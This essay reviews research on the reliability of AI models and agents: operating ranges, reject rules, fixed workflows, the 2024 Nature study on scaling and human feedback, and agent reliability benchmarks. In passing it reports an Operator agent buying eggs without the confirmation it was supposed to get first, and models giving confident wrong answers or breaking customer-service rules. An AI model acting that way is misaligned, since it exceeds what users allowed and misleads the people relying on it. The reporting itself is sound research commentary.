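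Even critics of opaque models accept that capability can come first when errors do little harm or are easy to catch. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who favours simpler models says that black boxes are generally fine for advertising or for labelling pictures of dogs, and that they may be all anyone needs when a person can verify or correct the output afterwards. Someone who asks for ten possible titles can quickly reject the bad ones, so a few poor suggestions would inconvenience her less than a refusal would. But she may have to read all of a long contract to check a summary of it.

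## The case for restricting where a strong system works

The third view is that people should keep the most capable system available and get predictability from how they deploy it. A company can limit the conditions in which the system runs, screen out tasks that are likely to fail, or divide the work into short steps with a person checking the results. The system keeps its weaknesses, but they do less damage if nobody gives it the tasks that expose them. Zhou and colleagues accept much of this, although they rank predictability above performance.

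### The operating range of a driverless car

Driverless cars are the most familiar example, because an operator can limit them to certain places and kinds of weather. Engineers call these limits the car's operational design domain. Zhou and colleagues argue that such cars should run only in conditions where they are predictably safe. They expect passengers to accept that a car won't take routes where the estimated risk is high or the estimate is very uncertain.

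Their formal definition of an operating range starts from all the situations a system may encounter, *D*, and a predictor, *p̂*. The operating range is the largest part of *D*, written *R*, that meets two conditions:

*V*(*p̂*, *R*) ≥ *ω* and E[*S*(*p̂*(*i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)] ≤ *σ*, with the average taken over *R*.

The first condition requires the predicted success rate within the range to be at least *ω*. The second requires the predictor's average score, where lower is better, to be at most *σ*. Without the second condition, a predictor that overestimates success rates could place every road within the range.

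Suppose car A makes 1,000 journeys. It arrives safely 95% of the time on 500 straight roads, 50% of the time on 300 moderately winding roads, and never on 200 very winding roads. Its overall success rate is 62.5%, as before. The owner wants a success rate of at least 90% and a Brier score of at most 0.1. Straight roads meet both conditions, since their best possible Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Very winding roads allow a perfect score of 0, because failure is certain, but they don't meet the first condition.

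Both thresholds apply to averages, so the definition includes some journeys the owner would probably want to exclude. She could add 62 journeys on moderately winding roads, each with a 50% chance of success, to the 500 on straight roads, and the average success rate would still be just above 90%. Zhou and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which accepts a case only if its own predicted chance of success reaches a threshold. With that threshold at 90%, car A would stay on straight roads.

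Restricting where car E drives won't help its owner if each journey has a 62.5% chance of success whatever the road and weather. Its success rate wouldn't reach 90% under any conditions, so the car would have no operating range at that standard. Someone who wants to keep the strongest system and restrict it therefore still has to find out whether its failures follow a pattern people can use.

### Screening tasks before a language model runs

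A language model has no obvious equivalent of roads and weather, so its operator needs another way to recognise tasks outside the range. One option is a reject rule. Traditionally, the operator runs the model and discards any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. An external predictor can instead reject a task before the model runs, which saves the cost of running it.

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, tested this on data wrangling, the conversion of untidy data, such as dates typed in different styles, into one format. They collected results from four GPT-3 models and 22 Google models on 119 kinds of conversion. To predict whether a model would succeed, they trained a random forest, a combination of 100 decision trees, on about 194,000 results and tested it on another 38,000. It used only information available before the model ran, including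 the model's size, the number of worked examples in the request and simple features of the text, such as whether it contained digits. Given one request that a GPT-3 model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor rated the first as more likely to succeed about 92% of the time. Using the models' own confidence instead raised this only slightly, to 93%.

In this study, rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures. But the predictor underestimated the chance of success on those tasks. Out of every 1,000 tasks, the rule rejected about 206 that would have failed and 8 that would have succeeded, so the success rate among rejected tasks was nearly 4%. The error did little harm here, but if a company wanted to keep the risk of an accident below 1%, an error of the same size could leave the real risk at 4%.

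Users might have been able to spot some of the likely failures themselves. The largest GPT-3 model got 56% of conversions right with one worked example and almost 90% with ten, so users could expect more errors on requests with few examples. The test was also fairly easy for the predictor, because the cases came from the same collection of tasks as the predictor's training data.

With a reject rule, models can be compared by how much of their work the operator can keep. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each model together with a predictor and measures how many tasks the pair must reject to keep errors within a set tolerance. If the operator tolerates no errors, the 80% model that fails only on tables does better than the 90% model with random errors, because the operator would have to reject all of the 90% model's work. Choosing the most capable model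 first and adding restrictions afterwards may therefore leave a smaller operating range than choosing the model and predictor together.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

A general-purpose model needs a predictor that works on tasks unlike those in its training data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint March 2025, *Nature* April 2026) describes a predictor based on what each task demands. A language model rates the task on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. It also rates how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest then turns these 19 numbers into a probability of success.

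The same scales can describe a model's abilities. An ability of 4 means the model has about a 50% chance of solving a task at level 4. One model in the study, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires no more than level 2 on any of these scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. Typical questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, reach level 4 or 5 on some scales, and the model gets 13.3% of that set right.

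In their hardest test, the researchers withheld entire benchmarks from the training data. The predictor then ranked successes above failures about 75% of the time, down from 84% on familiar tasks. Its predicted probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, with a typical gap of about 4 percentage points between predicted and actual success rates, up from 1 point on familiar tasks. Two predictors that worked from the wording of the question did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

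If a predictor falls from 84% to 75%, the operator may have to reject far more tasks. Suppose a model gets 80% of its tasks right and its operator will tolerate errors on only 5% of the tasks it accepts. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the operator could accept about 51 of every 100 tasks at 84%, but only about 22 at 75%. The real curves may have other shapes, which would change these numbers.

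The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the fall was largest for reasoning models, which work through steps before answering. Their figures dropped by 5 to 11 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 1 to 6 points for the other models. The researchers attribute the drop to the training data, which had too few very hard tasks and lacked many combinations of demands. They expect better coverage to restore most of the accuracy but had not tested this. For now, the result is awkward for the third view, because the strongest models in the study were mostly reasoning models.

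The 15 models also don't represent current systems. The newest were OpenAI's o1 and models related to DeepSeek-R1, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The researchers say the scales will need higher levels as AI improves. The study also covered only language tasks, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict an agent's success at a long task.

### Fixed workflows and human checkpoints

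Developers can also restrict an agent by deciding in advance what steps it will take. In a fixed workflow, the model does the work within each step, but ordinary software or a person determines what happens next. Developers can test each step separately, and a reviewer can see where a failure began.

Short sequences help because errors accumulate. If an agent succeeds at each step 98% of the time and every step has to go right, it will complete 5 steps about 90% of the time, 10 steps 82% of the time and 50 steps 36% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. A person who checks the work every few steps can catch a mistake before later steps build on it.

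Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, looked at how companies use such restrictions. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners about systems that included 86 in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 agents followed structured workflows. One of these, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It carries out each task on its own but can't change the overall plan. Only one of the 20 could explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

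The survey found similar limits. Of the 60 deployed systems for which practitioners reported the number of steps, 68% took at most 10 before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 31 systems for which practitioners answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work. Developers also limited what agents could do. One agent investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change the software.

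Engineers on these teams usually started with the most powerful models they could get, rather than choosing weaker ones for more predictable behaviour. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade some capability for control, but the organisations do this through the design of the whole system. This is close to what the third view recommends.

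Some teams combine a workflow with a reject rule. A second model scores the agent's answers, and those with low scores go to an expert. Experts also check a random sample of the high-scoring answers to find errors the second model missed.

The survey is good evidence that developers rely on restrictions, but weaker evidence that restrictions work. Pan and colleagues did not compare failure rates between restricted and freer agents, and 15 of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark for their own system. Teams also limited the number of steps for other reasons, including response time. The researchers recruited participants mostly through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so developers may have given agents more freedom since then.

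### What restriction gives up

People value general-purpose models because they can ask them for almost anything. An agent with three fixed steps loses most of that generality, and its owner might wonder whether ordinary software would be enough. A strong model can still be useful for a narrow job, because medical records and customer messages vary too much for simple rules. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 83% of practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred their agent to other software or to people doing the work. But they had all chosen to deploy an agent, so one would expect them to favour it.

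A company can also use the same model in many restricted jobs, each with its own limits. But it can't write a workflow for requests nobody has anticipated. A public chatbot receives many of these, so its operator has to depend on a predictor, or on users who can judge which requests are too hard.

Enforcing the limits is another problem. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) reports that a system prompt, an instruction the developer places ahead of the user's request, was not enough to confine small open models to chosen tasks. Other methods could, but their success varied from model to model. Limits outside the model, such as withholding permission to edit a database, don't depend on the model following instructions.

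Work outside the operating range still has to be done. If car A stays on straight roads, its owner needs another way to make the other 500 journeys. She may be able to drive them herself, but a clinic that sends difficult cases to a specialist needs one with time to see them.

Restrictions also go out of date, because a predictor learns from the results of particular models and a new model may fail on different tasks. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades could break workflows built around an older model's behaviour, and one team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. A company that always upgrades to the strongest model will face this problem often, because each upgrade makes its records of past failures less reliable.

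A reject rule can make those records harder to renew, because the company no longer sees how the model would have done on the rejected tasks. To find out whether the model's range can be extended, the company has to let it attempt some of those tasks under supervision. If car A never leaves straight roads, its owner won't learn that a software update has made it safe on winding ones.

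## What scaling and human feedback did to errors: the 2024 Nature study

A company that restricts a model to the tasks it does well needs to know how an upgrade will change the model's errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in September 2024, examined how errors changed across 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. Zhou and colleagues found that scaling models up and training them with human feedback produced more correct answers and made the models more consistent when users reworded a question. Wrong answers also became more common, because newer models attempted questions that older ones had left unanswered. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study shows how their methods affected errors only up to 2023.

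### The models and the tasks

The study covered ten of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were "raw", trained only to continue text, and the others had also gone through some form of shaping up.

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 can't show whether scaling or shaping caused a change in errors, because OpenAI changed both. The other two families can isolate the effect of shaping, because six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models each come in a raw and a shaped-up version with the same initial training. Differences within a pair should therefore come from shaping. But BLOOM's developers used only instruction tuning, so the cleanest evidence on human feedback comes from the three LLaMA pairs, which are three sizes of one model.

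The models worked through five sets of tasks:

| Task set | Items | What the model has to do | What makes an item harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | More carrying |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | More letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Less well-known cities |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings of difficulty |
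| Text transformation | 730 | Edit or reformat information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Longer texts and more editing |

The researchers gave each model every item in 15 different wordings, based on sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. They set the models to give their most probable output, which removes most random variation, and used no system prompt, so the models had no standing instruction to decline when unsure. This produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to mark by hand, so a program sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant by looking for common patterns in the text.

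To compare the five sets on a single scale of difficulty, the researchers surveyed people online, mostly non-experts, and used the responses to estimate what percentage of people would fail each item. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35 on this scale, unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scores 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. Because Toronto is so famous, that last score suggests that even the easiest geography items are probably hard for most people, so a model's failure on one of them is less worrying than a failure on an easy sum.

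### How the study measured reliability

Difficulty concordance measures how closely a model comes to succeeding on every item up to some level of difficulty and failing on every harder one. Two models that each get 60% of a task set right can differ in concordance. A model that solves the easiest 60% of items and none of the rest has perfect concordance. If the other model solves 60% of the items at every level of difficulty, knowing how hard an item is doesn't help predict whether the model will solve it.

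Most real models fall between these two. If a model's success rate declines along an S-shaped curve, its concordance depends on the curve's steepest slope. Zhou and colleagues convert this slope *x* to a score between 0 and 100 with the formula 100*x*/(*x* + 1), so a slope of 1 gives 50 and a slope of 4 gives 80.

Concordance is stricter than correlation. Suppose a model's success rate falls with every increase in difficulty, from 70% on the easiest items to 50% on the hardest. The rank correlation between difficulty and success is perfect, but the model still gets 30% of the easiest items wrong, and its concordance is low.

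Prompting stability measures whether a model's result survives a change of wording. For correct answers, the formula is

*s* = ½ [P(correct on another wording | correct on one) + P(not correct on another wording | not correct on one)],

where P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The lowest possible value is 0.5 and the highest is 1, and the researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 100. Consider a model that answers 60% of items correctly in all 15 wordings and the rest in none. Both probabilities are 1, so it scores 100. A model that answers every item correctly in 9 wordings out of 15 has the same average performance, but its probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and it scores 0. A model that gives a wrong answer to an item however the user words it counts as stable on that item.

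The researchers calculated each measure in two ways. One separates correct answers from all others, and the other separates incorrect answers from "prudent" ones, which are either correct or avoidant. These results, together with the proportions of correct and prudent answers, give six indicators for each model.

Zhou and colleagues also measure what share of a model's failures are wrong answers rather than avoided questions. The measure is *i*/(*a* + *i*), where *i* is the share of all answers that are incorrect and *a* the share that are avoidant. They call a high value "ultracrepidarianism", from an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Suppose an early model gets 20 questions in 100 right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong. Its score is 20/80, or 25%. If its successor gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong, the score is 45/50, or 90%.

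The ratio can be misleading without the error rate. A model that got 98 questions right and 2 wrong, and avoided none, would score 100%, although few users would complain about its accuracy.

### Where accuracy improved

Correct answers became more common as developers scaled and shaped their models, and every model did worse as items got harder. Difficulty and success were strongly correlated in every case except BLOOM models on addition. People can therefore use their sense of what is hard to roughly predict where a model will fail.

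But that forecast didn't identify a set of easy items on which the models were reliable. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items in any of the five task sets, once scores on the multiple-choice science questions were adjusted for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mostly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on items of low to medium difficulty.

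Gains on hard items can lower a model's concordance even if nothing gets worse. Suppose an old model gets 80% of easy items right, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. Its successor gets 82%, 75% and 50%. The new model is better at every level, but its success rate falls less steeply as items get harder, so difficulty is a weaker predictor of where it will fail. Lower concordance is therefore weak evidence that users are worse off.

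The effect on users depends on how they respond to the new model. With 100 items at each difficulty level, a user who gives the old model only the easy and medium items will get 70 wrong answers. If she gives the new model the same items, she will get 43. But if its successes on hard items persuade her to give it those too, she will get 93 wrong answers, along with 50 correct answers to hard items that may or may not be worth the extra errors.

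Concordance also tests only one predictor of errors, human difficulty, whereas the unpredictability measure *Q* uses the best predictor in a chosen set. An external predictor with records of a model's past failures might find patterns unrelated to how hard people find a task. The study shows that ordinary users had no region of easy tasks where they could rely on the models, but it leaves open whether the failures could have been predicted in another way.

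### From non-answers to wrong answers

In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that OpenAI trained with human feedback. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said that newer models answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also more incorrect" (quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*).

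To separate the effects of scaling from those of shaping, Zhou and colleagues plotted results against training compute separately for raw and shaped-up models. Shaped-up models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave far more wrong answers. Among raw models, larger ones gave more correct answers than smaller ones, but also considerably more incorrect ones, and *i*/(*a* + *i*), the proportion of incorrect responses among those that were either avoidant or incorrect, rose strongly with scale.

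Avoidance mostly didn't rise with difficulty. This matters because users can tolerate many non-answers if they come on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The last three GPT models avoided harder anagrams, geography questions and science questions more often, and a few LLaMA models did so on anagrams and science, but these correlations were weak. Elsewhere, avoidance sometimes rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing.

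The models still got some easy questions wrong and didn't reliably decline hard ones, so neither end of the difficulty scale was safe for users. In a second survey, participants judged the models' outputs and often accepted wrong answers as correct, so human checking did not make up for the models declining less often.

The way models avoided answering did improve somewhat. Raw models mostly produced text that could not be read as an answer, whereas shaped-up models more often responded with some form of "I don't know." Zhou and colleagues call this trend positive but found it inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

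### Steadier answers to reworded questions

Prompting stability was the only reliability measure that shaping clearly improved. The largest raw GPT-3 model and the raw LLaMA models were very sensitive to wording, even on unambiguous tasks such as addition. They could solve some easy items only when the researchers happened to use a suitable wording. The shaped-up GPT models were much less sensitive to wording, but shaping made less difference to the LLaMA models.

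This makes the model substantially more predictable for someone who types a question once and acts on the answer. Users of a raw model had to guess both whether it could do the task and whether their phrasing would work, and shaping made the phrasing matter less.

Prompt wording still affected results in some cases, and sensitivity to it varied with difficulty. Some wordings that did well on hard items produced more errors on easy ones, so a user who kept the phrasing that worked best on a difficult problem could get worse results on simpler ones. The researchers also weighted all 15 wordings equally because they had no data on how often people use each one. If most people use a few common phrasings, the stability they experience could be higher or lower than reported.

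### Confidence after human feedback

A user who can't judge an answer from the difficulty of the question might look at the model's confidence instead, but human feedback may make that less reliable too. Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, among other work, as evidence that training with human feedback can ruin calibration. They see this as one reason people's own expectations of difficulty matter, since those may be the best remaining way to predict whether an answer is correct.

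A company can partly repair this damage by testing the model on questions with known answers and raising the confidence it requires before accepting an answer. An overconfident model may still assign more confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, so GPT-4's result is weaker evidence of unpredictable errors than it may first appear. However, a member of the public using a chatbot has no test set for correcting its confidence figures.

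### Whether the raw models were ever cautious

The most important doubt about the study is whether the early models' non-answers showed caution. A raw model that responds to a sum with unrelated text has failed to treat the sum as a request, which is different from recognising the limits of its knowledge. If most of the early models' avoidance was of this kind, shaping could not have removed much caution from them.

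The invented figures used above for *i*/(*a* + *i*) show how much this matters. The early model attempted 40 of 100 questions and got 20 right. If someone had got it to attempt the other 60 with the same accuracy, it would have got 50 right and 50 wrong. Its successor, with 50 right and 45 wrong, is slightly more accurate on the questions it attempts. Yet the number of wrong answers has risen from 20 to 45, and the ultracrepidarianism score from 25% to 90%. Both increases could come entirely from a model learning to respond to requests.

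Accuracy on attempted questions would help to test this explanation. It equals *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* is the share of responses that are correct and *i* is the share that are incorrect. It isn't one of the study's six indicators, but it can be calculated from two of them, because *i* is the share of responses that are not prudent. If this figure rose from raw to shaped-up models, users got more wrong answers but could trust each answer more. If it fell, the newer models were answering questions they were less able to answer. A fair comparison would also have to allow for difficulty, since the questions a raw model attempts may be easier or harder than the ones it avoids.

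The raw models' sensitivity to wording supports the objection. If a model can do a sum when it is phrased one way but gives a non-answer when it is phrased another way, the failure reflects the phrasing more than any lack of arithmetic. Later work on factual recall also suggests that the format of a request can hide what a raw model knows. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a raw model, which completed text, with its instruction-tuned version, which replied through a chat interface. The raw model scored 0.116 higher overall and did better on every type of fact tested.

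The researchers also got that base model to abstain by including examples with blank answers in the prompt and using training data to set a confidence threshold. The model reached an F1 score of 0.773 on deciding when to give no answer. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the model's blanks that were justified with the share of questions calling for a blank that received one. A raw model can thus contain more knowledge and abstain more selectively than its replies to ordinary requests suggest. This is one result on one kind of task, from models newer than those in the *Nature* study, so it can't show how GPT-3 or the first LLaMA models would have done in a better format.

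Zhou and colleagues can reasonably reply that they set out to study reliability from the user's point of view. Ordinary people type requests in ordinary language, and it matters to them whether they notice a failure, whatever caused it. A patient who asks about a drug dose and gets a list of further questions will look elsewhere. If she gets a confident but wrong number, she may act on it. Failures therefore did become harder for users to notice, even if the models had never been cautious.

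The same reply doesn't support the stronger claim that human feedback makes models less prudent. Supporting that claim would require a baseline that understood the request and sometimes declined it. Shaping also doesn't always reduce avoidance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that instruction tuning raised both accuracy and false abstention, in which a model declines a question it could have answered. In one test, the abstention rate on answerable questions was 34.5%. The models declined questions labelled as unknown more often than answerable ones, but not selectively enough to separate the two groups.

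These results are consistent with each other if shaping makes models answer more or less readily, depending on the model and prompt, without making them accurate at identifying when they should answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer, also found no improvement in abstention with scale.

### What the developers were aiming for

Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that scaling and shaping necessarily harm reliability. They suggest that the results may reflect what developers wanted. Developers sought high scores on benchmarks, which reward a correct answer to a hard question as much as one to an easy question. They also wanted models to look diligent by giving a meaningful response to every request.

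Training may have favoured difficult tasks and confident answers. Larger training datasets tend to include more difficult text, and developers may give extra weight to authoritative sources, which often contain sophisticated examples. Simple examples then have less influence on what the model learns. When shaping the models, developers usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain, and the study quotes one group's aim of building models that are "never evasive". The researchers propose changing these incentives by including in the training objective how difficult people expect tasks to be and the errors people make when checking answers.

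This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Testing it would require training the same raw model twice, rewarding appropriate refusals in one version and penalising them in the other. The nine pairs of raw and shaped-up models can show that shaping went along with fewer non-answers and more errors, but not which part of the shaping was responsible.

Public statements about the study were less hedged than the paper. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, researcher Wout Schellaert describes models as "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". The clearest drop is between raw and shaped-up models. Among the shaped-up models, the strongest in each family had the best accuracy and prompting stability, but did no better, or did worse, on the remaining indicators. Those indicators fluctuated without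 clear improvement, which is disappointing but not a steady decline.

### Criticism and the researchers' follow-up

Most of the published criticism concerned the choice of models. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts praised the work but noted that it omitted OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI had released o1 only two weeks earlier, and *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023. Pablo Haya, a researcher in computational linguistics, thought the conclusions probably extended to models built like their predecessors, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. He expected o1 to be different, and said that an early version, o1-preview, already did significantly better on the paper's example prompts, which GPT-4 had failed.

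Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data, objected to some of the tasks. He argued that anagrams, long sums and questions about distances between cities are particularly hard for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for them. This limits how well the error rates reflect everyday use. The text transformation set partly addresses his objection, since it includes jobs such as rescheduling an agenda, and the researchers found failures on easy items there too. It is the smallest set, though, with 73 kinds of task and ten items of each.

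The study excluded models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which the researchers listed as a limitation. A model that passes sums to a calculator program, for instance, could avoid the study's most memorable failures without getting better at recognising its own limits.

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from o1-preview, the smaller o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one pair of examples, o1-preview unscrambled a 19-letter string into "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" for "myyum", an anagram of "yummy". On some very hard tasks, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and returned a wrong answer instead of declining.

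These examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how often. The researchers chose pairs in which a model solved a hard item and failed an easy one, and they drew the examples of missing refusals from the hardest 1% of items in each task set. Haya tried only a few prompts, so his trial can't show how common the improvements were either. His report that o1-preview had improved and the researchers' examples of its failures can both be accurate, because a model may make far fewer mistakes overall and still make some that no user would expect.

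## What newer models and agents show

Models from 2025 and 2026 are more accurate than earlier ones, and some state confidence that better matches their accuracy. But they still fail some tasks that people find easy, and neither stated confidence nor repeated runs reliably reveal their errors. The broadest evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues' tests of AI agents. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

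### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

A journalist once asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that it was supposed to get first. A chatbot run by New York City gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. An average success rate would not have warned anyone of either problem, so Rabanser and colleagues measure four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics:

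| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Introduce faults, rename data fields, paraphrase instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent for its confidence, from 0 to 100, after each task |
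| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations | Have GPT-4o read the record of each run |

The agents worked through two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Its results are less certain because only 26 tasks remained after the researchers dropped the flawed ones.

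Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In their plain-language summary, Rabanser and colleagues say the models have become "only slightly more reliable". But the dimensions of reliability improved at very different rates.

### Consistency has improved little

Agents often fail at a task on one run and solve it on another, and the newest models do not reliably do better. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but carried them out in a different order. Results varied even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. The remaining variation can come from details such as how a provider's computers round numbers. Many users run agents at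 higher temperatures, and the researchers warn that these users may get less consistent results than the reported figures suggest.

The preprint's formula for measuring how consistent outcomes were was wrong. It divided the variance of a task's five outcomes by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, this ratio is 1.25 when the outcomes are mixed and 0 when they all agree. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got the same score as one that succeeded in two, so the average mostly reflected the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers spotted the mistake. With the new formula, (2*p* − 1)², an agent scores 0.36 for four successes in five runs and 0.04 for two.

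Even the corrected score depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds in half of all its runs can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds in only 10% can't score below 0.64, because most of its runs have the same outcome, failure. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since some may fail the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways of attempting a task, so their runs differ more.

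An agent's consistency also limits how well anyone can forecast its success. Its consistency score on a task is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its success rate, and the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect on that task is *p*(1 − *p*). If an agent's consistency averages 0.6 across tasks, even a forecaster who knows its success rate on every task can't expect an average Brier score below 0.1.

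### Better calibration, but few warnings

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude family. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Faulty tests may also have made earlier agents look more overconfident than they were. If an agent solves a task but the answer key is wrong, its justified confidence counts as overconfidence. Calibration improved markedly when the researchers removed the flawed τ-bench tasks. Still, every agent remained severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models did modestly better.

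The results for discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, were less encouraging. On GAIA, discrimination did not noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but from a low level. The researchers also checked whether accuracy rises when a user keeps only the answers an agent is most confident about. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding answers at random, though it helped slightly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. On GAIA most models benefited a little, and three did particularly well. An airline could therefore gain little from discarding most of these agents' low-confidence answers, while a company with research tasks like GAIA's might gain something.

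Greater accuracy can improve an agent's calibration even if the agent gets no better at assessing its own reliability. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is overconfident by 40 percentage points at 50% accuracy, but by only 10 at 80% accuracy. The Brier score, which is still one of the twelve metrics, also depends on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think developers have probably trained recent models to be better calibrated, but can't confirm this because the companies don't disclose their methods.

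### Rewording, faults and rule violations

Most agents now cope well with technical faults. Accuracy usually stayed close to normal when the researchers made 20% of tool calls fail or changed the format of dates and data fields. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The customer service requests in τ-bench allow few valid sequences of actions, however they are phrased, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA research question can lead an agent to a different search. Shaping made the models in the 2024 study less sensitive to wording, but that gain seems to carry over only partly to agents.

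Safety improved more clearly, with the latest models breaking far fewer of the airline's rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common type of violation. A company that can't foresee an agent's errors still benefits if those errors do less harm. However, these results rely on GPT-4o's judgement of what counted as a violation.

The preprint describes all twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy", which goes too far. The conference version more cautiously presents its way of separating reliability from capability as one of several options. Besides the links to accuracy already mentioned, a wrong refund can count both as a failed task and as a violation. For agents that succeed more than half the time, most of these links favour the more accurate ones. Newer models should therefore have gained some reliability just by becoming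 more accurate, which makes the small overall improvement more disappointing.

### Systematic and random errors

Repeated runs can also show what kind of error a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or inconsistently. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

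error = bias² + variance.

Bias is systematic error, such as a steady preference for one wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Variance is random error, the scatter of the answers around the model's average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

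Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this. To check, they compared runs of the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question still had a larger random share, although their accuracy was almost the same. An unusually long chain of reasoning is therefore a sign that another run might give a different answer, but only weak evidence that the current answer is wrong.

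Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. The random share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced systematic error much faster than random error, so their remaining error was mostly random.

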